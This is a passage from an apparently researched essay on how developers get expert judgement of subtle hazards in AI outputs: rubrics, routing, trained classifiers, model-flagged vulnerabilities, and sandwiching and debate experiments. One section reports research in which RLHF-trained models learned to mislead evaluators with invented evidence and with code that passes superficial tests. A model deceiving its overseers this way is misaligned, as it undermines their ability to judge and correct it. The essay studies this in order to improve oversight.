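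By June 2026 xAI had apparently run into trouble with the new approach. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported on 3 June, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the company had stopped recruiting specialists after months of looking for accountants, scientists and comedians. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, which relays the same report, adds that the sources did not expect the pause to be permanent and said that applications had overwhelmed the company's human resources department. If so, xAI had enough experts who wanted the work but too few people to select them.

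The pause did not mean that xAI had returned to generalists. On 8 June, Liang's *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (2026) described a new recruitment effort, though tutors hired for their language may not be specialists in anything else. A day later, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that the team still included hundreds of experts. It's unclear whether xAI reached its tenfold target, or when it resumed hiring specialists.

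The episode shows that xAI thought specialists were worth paying for, but it's poor evidence that they catch more hazards. xAI wanted them to make Grok better at everything from taxes to humour, and none of the reports compares their labels with those of the people they replaced.

### Rubrics that experts write once

Developers can save expert time by asking specialists to write down what a good answer must contain and leaving the scoring to others. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark released in 2025, OpenAI had 262 physicians help write criteria for judging answers in 5,000 realistic health conversations. A criterion might be whether the answer tells the user to get emergency care. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and a language model checks the answer against the list.

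The physicians write the criteria once, and developers can apply them to every new model. If a developer tests 30 models with a $480 item, the item costs $16 per answer. Criteria also help generalists notice missing warnings, which they find hard to do unaided. Someone who doesn't know that two medicines interact can still check whether an answer warns against combining them.

But most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one conversation, so a developer can't apply them to new questions from users. They also cover only what a physician thought of in advance. If an answer mentions a third medicine that isn't in the criteria, a grader who follows the list has no reason to mark it down.

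The *SciHazard* team automated even the writing of criteria. For each question, a model searches for evidence and writes a ten-item checklist of what a workable answer would need. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores for how workable the answers were agreed with the experts' scores at 0.55 without the checklist and 0.76 with it, on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The team then used the experts' 173 items to check a grader that scored everything else. If each of the 31 systems in the study answered all 3,000 questions, the $83,000 of expert work comes to about 90 cents per graded answer. This is good value only if the grader is as reliable on the other answers as it was on those 173.

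### Sending only the hard items to experts

Routing means letting models or generalists label most of the material and passing the rest to specialists. *SciHazard* assigns severity labels this way, with human experts deciding only when three models tie or refuse. GlobalLogic's old skipping rule was also routing, and it was cheap because raters didn't need to be able to answer a cardiology question to skip it.

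Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, tried to choose the items more systematically. They collected MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, each labeled by both people and a language model. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with any given mixture of human and machine labels, and used its predictions to decide which comparisons people should label. Reward models trained on the resulting mixtures performed better than those trained on either kind of label alone. Human labels were especially useful for prompts that raised a moderate safety concern, perhaps because models already handle the obvious cases well.

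This is encouraging about cost, but a router can miss subtle hazards. A router learns from some measure of success, and if that measure gives high scores to the same fluent mistakes that generalists approve, training won't teach the router to forward those items. Routing by disagreement fails more obviously. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, every generalist passed the same 35 subtle hazards, so a rule that forwards only disputed items would forward none of them.

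A random check is a simple remedy. Those 35 hazards are among 985 answers that everyone considered safe. If an expert who can recognise them reads 100 of those answers at random, the chance of finding at least one hazard is about 98%. At 23 minutes per answer, this costs about $3,300. The expert would find only three or four of the 35 on average, but the developer would learn that the labels had a problem and roughly how large it was.

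Developers could also sort answers by topic. A generalist can usually tell that a question is about medicine, even when they can't judge the answer, so a developer could send every medical answer to a clinician. That costs more than sending only disputed answers, but it doesn't depend on someone suspecting a problem first.

### Templates for crowd workers

In *SURE*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the Korean telecoms company KT wanted crowd workers to label answers in medicine, law and finance, although they admit that judging whether an AI may respond at all in these fields often takes expert knowledge. They therefore adopted a policy that the model should give no specific professional advice, and used a template that turns the label into a count.

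For these fields, the template requires a refusal and a recommendation to consult a professional. General information and a caution are optional. Crowd workers first discard irrelevant or badly written answers, then count the elements in the rest.

| Required elements | Optional elements | Safety score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Any number | 0 |
| 1 | Any number | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
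| 2 | 2 or more | 4 |

A score of 1 or more counts as safe. Han and colleagues used these and similar labels for harmful content to build a dataset of 17,278 prompts and 35,615 answers. Three rounds of training on it raised Llama 3 8B's average safety score on two benchmarks from 69% to 79%.

Anyone can count these elements, so the labels should be cheap and consistent. But a worker can apply the template correctly and still label a subtly hazardous answer safe. Suppose an answer recommends two medicines that nobody should combine and ends with "please consult a doctor". It contains one required element, so it scores 1 and counts as safe. Han and colleagues tell workers to correct or delete any errors they find before scoring, but only a worker who knows about the drug interaction would find this one.

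The template is more useful if the model learns from it to refuse and refer, because an answer that gives no advice can't recommend the wrong medicines. In Wu and colleagues' medical cases, though, giving no advice was riskier than following the advice of any of the models. KT may reasonably prefer not to offer medical advice, but a developer whose users rely on the model for it can't avoid the need for expertise by training the model to refuse.

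### Training a classifier on a small expert set

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 people in the UK each talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. The researchers wanted to catch harmful advice before anyone read it, which required expert judgement at a scale and speed that no panel could provide. They recruited licensed clinicians, occupational coaches and family counsellors to write rubrics and grade sample answers from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful). They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the grades.

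The trained model chose the correct level for 70% of new answers. A second version, which only separated safe answers (levels 0 and 1) from harmful ones (levels 3 and 4), was right 96% of the time. On that easier task, the same small model scored 77% without the training, and GPT-4o scored 93% without any training for the task.

Training on the professionals' grades improved the small model a great deal, but it did only modestly better than a larger model that had never seen them. It would still be hasty for a developer to skip the experts, because without their grades the Institute could not have known that GPT-4o was right 93% of the time.

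The 96% figure excludes level 2, the middle of the scale. During the study, the classifier was supposed to block everything above level 1, so the boundary that mattered most in practice was between levels 1 and 2. The researchers tested the classifier only on the clear cases, though they used it on all of them, so the figure doesn't show how well it separated level 1 from level 2.

If a tenth of all answers belonged in the middle of the scale and the classifier got half of those right, its overall accuracy would be about 91%. The true figure could be higher or lower.

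Some subtle hazards probably belong in that middle level. A professional who has to imagine the reader might well give a 2 to an exercise plan that suits most people but could hurt someone recovering from an eating disorder, or to a correct answer that lacks a warning. Other subtle hazards, such as a wrong dose in a reassuring paragraph, are severe and would get a 4, because the scale measures how bad the harm would be, not how hard it is to see. Restoring the middle level would make the test represent borderline advice more accurately, but the Institute would still need to know how many of the severe items a lay reader would have missed. If most of them were blatant, the 96% figure is weak evidence about the subtle ones.

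In the study, the classifier flagged few messages. After reviewing them, the researchers concluded that 0.09% of everything GPT-4o wrote was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one such message. The review didn't cover messages the classifier let through, so the 0.09% is better read as a minimum. Luettgau and colleagues also report that no participants reported exposure to harmful content, which is reassuring only about obvious harm. Three-quarters of the people who received advice later said they had followed it, so a hazard that nobody noticed could still have had consequences.

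Professionals could look for such hazards in a random sample of the unflagged messages, but this is expensive because the hazards are rare. If the classifier had missed a hazard in one message in 1,000, they would have to read about 3,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At $85 an hour, the reading would cost about $4,000 if each message took a minute and nearly $100,000 if each took 23 minutes.

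## Whether models can flag hazards their overseers cannot recognise

Finding one hazard among thousands of unflagged messages is slow, so a developer will want a model to do it. The best models know enough to help. OpenAI's o3 beat most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and GPT-4o did well on the AI Security Institute's clear cases without any training for the task. But a flag helps only if the overseer can decide whether to believe it.

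An overseer can confirm some hazards as soon as somebody points them out. An annotator who missed that a set of instructions uses bleach in step two and glass cleaner in step five can read both labels. Other hazards take more work to confirm. If a model warns that a piece of software lets attackers in, a programmer may need hours to find out whether it does. The overseer can't confirm some hazards at all, for instance because the facts are classified or because the harm depends on how one unusual reader will react.

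These cases depend on the overseer as well as the hazard. A pharmacist can immediately confirm a drug interaction that a generalist would need some time to look up.

The cost of using a model's flags depends on how hard they are to check. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 messages contain a subtle hazard, and that a model flags 80 of them along with 1% of the harmless messages. Somebody has to check about 1,080 flags. At $85 an hour, this costs about $1,500 if each check takes one minute and $35,000 if it takes 23. If nobody can check the flags, the developer has to either block all 1,080 messages, over 90% of which are harmless, or ignore the model.

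### Hazards an overseer can confirm once shown

Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who sees patients on her own, listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, which can be a sign of a congenital heart defect. She told Michigan Public (2026) that on any other day she would have missed it and sent the child home. She credited AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes and warn them of possible errors. Njeri didn't have to rely on the tool alone, because she could hear the sound herself. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis.

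Penda Health, the network of clinics where she works, tested the tool in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and more than 9,600 patients. Clinicians with the tool made better decisions and kept better records. But according to ReachMD, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of patients in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

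The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. If the two groups were about the same size, the margin of error on the difference is at least 0.6 percentage points either way, so the tool could have prevented almost a fifth of failures or caused a good many more. An infant with an undiagnosed heart defect might also have seemed well for more than two weeks, in which case the trial would have counted a missed diagnosis as a success.

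Experts can also change their minds when a model shows them evidence. A bioassay measures what a substance does to a biological system, and databases label each one by its format, such as whether it used cells or a whole organism. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label 1,097 assays from their written descriptions. The models' majority vote differed from the database's label for 43 assays.

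A senior curator reviewed 17 of these disputes, starting from the same text the models had seen. The curator immediately agreed with the models on six, and agreed on six more after reading the evidence they cited. On another four, the curator found the models' label plausible but would not settle on a label. On the last, the curator sided with the database.

One of the revised labels was for a test on a yeast. The curator had followed the title in labelling it "cell-based", but the official definitions count single-celled organisms as organisms, so anyone who reads them can see that the models were right. In the dispute the models lost, several of them quoted the fact that the malaria parasite is a single-celled organism, but still chose "cell-based". An overseer who checked only the quotation would have approved the wrong label.

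These labels don't concern safety, and van Weesep and colleagues relied on a single curator. They also did not show the curator equally fluent evidence for a wrong label, so it is unclear how many of the other revisions were corrections and how many came from persuasion. Still, an audit of 1,000 records cost only $3 to $9, so a developer could afford to have a model check every label and pay an expert to review only the disputed ones.

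Models can make jargon understandable to overseers if they explain their reasoning. The three models that labelled the ExpGuard data had to write out their reasoning before choosing a category. One of the prompts is a request for instructions on giving a nutrient enema using parenteral nutrition solutions. Choi and colleagues include an explanation that these solutions are made for intravenous use and that giving them as an enema risks infection and injury. A generalist can look up "parenteral" in seconds, but a guard model that returns only "unsafe" does not show them what to look up.

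An explanation doesn't settle every dispute. Another prompt is a question about how to conduct voir dire, the questioning of potential jurors, so as to exclude people with diverse viewpoints. According to the explanation, lawyers routinely try to select favourable jurors, but this particular aim is "problematic". An overseer who understands the term still has to decide whether they agree with that judgement, and no lawyer checked the label.

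### Hazards that take a costly test to confirm

Software flaws are the clearest example of hazards that models can find faster than people can check. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives security researchers access to its strongest models to find and repair vulnerabilities. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the project had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the total at more than 29,000, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The company said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate the rest.

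EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives Anthropic's own count, in which external reviewers confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 vulnerability candidates they reviewed, or 94%. Nobody had reported most of these flaws before the models did, which is strong evidence that a model can recognise hazards its overseers have overlooked.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had a much worse experience. He received 45 reports from Anthropic, 34 of which were public by early November. Of those 34, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Even if all nine prove real, fewer than half of the 34 reports will have been right.

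The gap has several possible explanations. Programmers have examined curl for decades, so the easy flaws are probably gone. Anthropic has begun to let maintainers do the checking, so these reports may not have gone through the review behind the 94% figure. Stenberg may also be stricter than the reviewers about what counts as a vulnerability rather than a bug.

Between 26 August and 2 November, the number of reviewed candidates behind the 94% figure rose by 1,368, but the number confirmed rose by 1,433, so Anthropic must have reversed some earlier rejections or changed how it counts. The figure also covers only reviewed candidates. The remaining 31,590 include about 1,800 false alarms if they are as good as the reviewed ones, and nearly 18,000 if they are as poor as curl's. Neither rate measures how many flaws the models missed, because nobody knows how many there are.

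VulnCheck, a security company, emphasises that Anthropic's public ledger lists only 217 flaws as fixed. That's a fair criticism of the project, but a flaw can be real even if nobody has fixed it. VulnCheck also counts some 1,650 duplicates against the project, but if other people had found the same flaws independently, the duplicates are further evidence that the models were right.

The models thus find flaws at little cost to whoever runs them, while maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to check the findings. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. A developer who adds a hazard-flagging model to its labelling process could similarly leave its clinicians and chemists spending hours checking the model's flags, with less time for unflagged answers.

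Medical diagnosis raises a similar problem. A physician who gets a suggested diagnosis of a rare disease from a model may have to order a biopsy or call a specialist to check it. The physician has to decide whether the suggestion is worth the cost and risk of the test before knowing whether it is right.

### Hazards the overseer cannot confirm

Anthropic has built a classifier to detect conversations that might help somebody build a nuclear weapon, a subject that most of its staff may not fully know. It worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) describes the agency's list of warning signs, which separate worrying questions from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. On a few hundred artificial prompts, the classifier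 caught about 95% of the worrying ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

Anthropic's staff can check whether the classifier follows the list, but they have to trust the NNSA that the list is complete, because the reasons behind it may be secret. The project shows that a developer can use experts' judgement without seeing all of their evidence, but not that a model can find hazards by itself, since the agency's specialists supplied the knowledge and could confirm the results. Prompts written with the same list in mind are also probably easier to classify than questions from someone trying to hide their purpose.

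For other hazards, no agency can confirm whether the model is right. A model might predict that a sympathetic message will make one isolated reader in 10,000 more likely to hurt themselves. Asking a specialist wouldn't settle the matter, because three trained psychiatrists hardly agreed on how likely such messages were to cause harm. A controlled trial might settle it, but no developer could ethically run one.

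When overseers cannot verify a model's warning, they can look at its record on hazards that somebody can confirm. If the model is right about drug interactions 95% of the time, that is some reason to trust its other warnings. But this assumes that the model is equally reliable when nobody can check, which is hard to justify if its training rewarded only answers that people could check.

### Hazards that models miss

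Models also overlook dangers that an expert would see in the transcript. Spring Health, a mental-health company, developed the VERA-MH benchmark, in which a model judge scores how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested the judge against six of the company's licensed clinicians. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts.

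The clinicians' consensus gave 106 ratings of "high potential for harm". Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 77% of these and GPT-5.2 identified 85%, so the judges missed between 16 and 24 of them. Sonnet agreed with the clinicians slightly better overall, with an alpha of 0.82 against 0.78 for GPT-5.2, but it had the lowest recall of the four judges. A developer who chose a judge by its overall agreement with experts would therefore have chosen the one that missed the most high-harm ratings, although these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

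The clinicians' ratings had an alpha of 0.77, and adding GPT-4o as another rater hardly changed it. A single clinician might therefore have missed about as many of the serious problems as a model did. However, clinicians and GPT-4o missed somewhat different problems. The clinicians marked a chatbot down for diagnosing the user in 27 of 270 ratings, while GPT-4o did so in only one of 90.

Most of these problems are easy to confirm once somebody has named them. Anyone can reread a conversation to see whether the chatbot asked about suicide or gave a crisis line number. The clinicians agreed far more closely than the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, probably because the clinicians used a form with 30 specific items and got feedback as they went. A generalist with the same form could presumably check many of the judge's flags, but would also have to look for problems the judge didn't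 flag.

*CounselBench* (2025) found a more consistent bias in model judges. One hundred mental-health professionals evaluated answers to counselling questions written by language models and human therapists. Model judges scored the models' answers higher than the professionals did and often missed safety concerns that the professionals raised. A developer who replaced clinicians with such a judge would get a reassuring report partly because the judge failed to recognise hazards.

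Dedicated guard models do even worse on some material. On the ExpGuard test, several general moderation services scored near zero, while WildGuard reached an F1 of 84.4% on prompts and 77.4% on answers. But if all three labelling models had judged a hazard harmless, the test would have labelled it safe, and experts audited only the finance items. The test therefore mostly measures whether a guard model can identify hazards that larger models already identify, and provides little evidence about hazards they would miss.

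The lowest figure comes from a study of very small guard models, *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026). Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts and trained smaller classifiers to imitate it. They then tested all the models on other prompts in seven categories of harm. For harmful advice, which includes medical, legal and financial advice, every model, including Llama Guard 3, had a recall of about 14%.

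Some of the other 86% would still have been blocked, because models sometimes put a prompt in the neighbouring category of illicit acts, which counts as a miss for harmful advice. The study reports an overall block rate for three models, which blocked between 71% and 77% of harmful prompts across all categories. Most of the misses on harmful advice were still serious, because the models called the prompt safe.

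da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category, which stretches beyond specialist advice to any harm that somebody presents as advice. Since models of very different sizes failed alike, they argue, size can't be the cause. But the small models had all learned from Llama Guard 3's labels, so they would share its blind spots however clear the category was. The reference labels may also be wrong. The researchers converted them from the categories of older benchmarks and never compared the result with human judgement. An overseer could probably confirm many of these hazards by reading the prompts, but the study doesn't show how many.

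### When the overseer misleads the model

A model's warning is most valuable when the overseer has missed something, but an overseer who explains their own view first may make the model miss it too. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 21 configurations of eight models.

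Each model first suggested diagnoses and next steps from the case description alone. It then saw the same description with a clinician's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis. In one version, an expert's notes included the correct diagnosis. In the other, the notes omitted it and recommended steps that an inexperienced clinician might take, some of them harmful.

After reading the misleading notes, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o's rate fell by almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. The expert's notes raised the average by 20 points, partly because the models copied the right answer from the expert's list. A model's agreement with a clinician whose notes it has read is therefore weak evidence that the clinician is right.

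The models also repeated many of the harmful steps. Independent clinicians had rated how badly each step could hurt a patient.

| Worst likely harm | Steps repeated, average of all models | After a majority filter | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro (high reasoning) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 58% | 22% | 90% | 39% |
| Moderate | 55% | 23% | 88% | 34% |
| Severe | 41% | 10% | 90% | 31% |
| Death | 32% | 5% | 78% | 11% |

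Some of this repetition may not be copying. Gemini 3 Pro included 39% of the mildly harmful steps even though the notes barely moved its recommendations towards the clinician's, so it would probably have suggested some of those steps without the notes.

The majority filter keeps only the steps that a model recommends in more than half of 20 runs. It works well here because the models recommended many of the worst steps only occasionally. But a developer who applied it to warnings would lose any correct warning that a model raised in fewer than half its runs. Voting among annotators likewise removes rare insights along with rare mistakes.

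Other remedies seem to have fewer drawbacks. In the three models tested, telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered accuracy lost to the misleading notes and kept the benefit of good ones. An overseer can also ask for the model's opinion before giving their own. A labelling project would then hide the human label from the model until the model had recorded its judgement, as well as hiding the model's label from the human.

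These errors are easier for an overseer to catch at some steps than at others. A doctor can look up whether two drugs interact, but may need days of tests to learn that they have been investigating the wrong disease. The notes make the errors harder to catch because the clinician's idea appears in them as part of the model's analysis, and the clinician may mistake it for independent support.

### Training on judgements that overseers get wrong

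Developers could try to train a model to flag subtle hazards by rewarding it whenever an overseer accepts its warning. This works if the overseer can confirm the hazard. If not, the overseer will reject some correct warnings, and the model will learn to stop giving them. It may also learn to give warnings that sound right, whether or not they are correct.

Wen and colleagues (2024) observed something similar in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and write computer programs, then had people judge the results in three to ten minutes. People approved of the models' work more often after the training, but the work was no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% on the reading task and by 18 percentage points on the programming task.

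Simple arithmetic shows why this can look like progress. Suppose that an overseer approves every correct answer and a share *f* of the wrong ones. If a share *c* of all answers is correct, the approval rate is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*.

When half the answers are correct and *f* is 41%, the overseer approves 70.5% of all answers. If training raises *f* to 65% without changing *c*, approval rises to 82.5%. An overseer who saw only the approval rates might conclude that the share of correct answers had risen from 50% to 70%, which would have produced nearly the same increase.

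Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone. On the reading task, they learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to argue for them more consistently. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to run. The evaluators could have confirmed many of the errors with more time, so these hazards were time-consuming to recognise rather than impossible. The models were small by today's standards, and the time limits were tight, though no tighter than those in much paid annotation.

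The same thing could happen with medical advice. A second model that points out a dangerous dose would help, unless the developer trained it on the approval of the same generalists who missed the danger.

### Sandwiching experiments

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise models on tasks they can't judge unaided. These methods are hard to test because people can't tell whether the supervision worked without knowing the right answer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, now called sandwiching. Researchers choose a subject in which a model has more knowledge than the non-experts who supervise it, but experts can still judge the result. The non-experts work on the task with the model's help, and the experts assess their work only at the end.

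This lets researchers study the third case safely for hazards, because the experimenter can confirm a hazard that the overseer in the experiment can't.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reports an early experiment in which non-experts answered difficult exam questions, and questions about stories they had little time to read, while chatting with a model they knew to be unreliable. They did better than either they or the model did alone. So people can sometimes get more knowledge out of a model than it offers at first, even when they lack that knowledge themselves.

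In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, whereas more convincing answers made people less accurate in Wen and colleagues' study. This may be largely because each debater faced an opponent with an incentive to expose false claims. The debaters could also support their arguments with quotations the judge knew were genuine, but no such quotations exist for a prediction about how a reader will feel.

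A more recent Google study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to ordinary professional oversight. A system called g-AMIE interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios and drafted notes, a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. It was not supposed to give the patient medical advice itself. An experienced primary care doctor reviewed and edited the drafts and decided whether to send the message. For comparison, early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as g-AMIE. The reviewing doctors did not know whose drafts they had.

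Independent physicians, who could see the correct answers, rated the diagnoses before and after editing.

| Who wrote the draft | Scenarios in which the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis |
| --- | --- |
| Early-career doctors | 20% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 17% |
| g-AMIE | 7% |

The reviewers' edits made g-AMIE's diagnosis worse in 13 of the 60 scenarios (22%) and better in four. This is partly because g-AMIE left less to improve. Its first choice was correct in 82% of scenarios after editing, according to an automatic rater. But the reviewers evidently couldn't tell which parts to leave alone, even though they were qualified doctors with a median of 12 years' experience and had access to the full conversation.

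Each scenario had ten "red flag" symptoms that a careful clinician should ask about. g-AMIE covered 64% of them, while the two groups of clinicians covered 40% and 52%. A reviewer reading a transcript can easily fail to notice that a question was never asked, but a checklist would make the omission obvious. Most of these omissions are therefore hazards that overseers can confirm once shown, whereas a wrong diagnosis would usually take further tests to confirm.

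Vedadi and colleagues warn that the study probably underestimates clinicians, who had to work in an unfamiliar way, by text and with actors. Google also had an interest in showing its system at its best. Yet the result fits Wu and colleagues' finding that doctors often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested.

Developers often treat an expert's edit as a correction and train the model on it. If Google did that with these diagnoses, the edits that would make g-AMIE worse would outnumber those that would make it better by three to one. Before training on edits, a developer could have a second specialist compare a sample of the drafts with their edited versions, without knowing which is which. That is expensive, but it would show whether the overseers know enough to correct the model.
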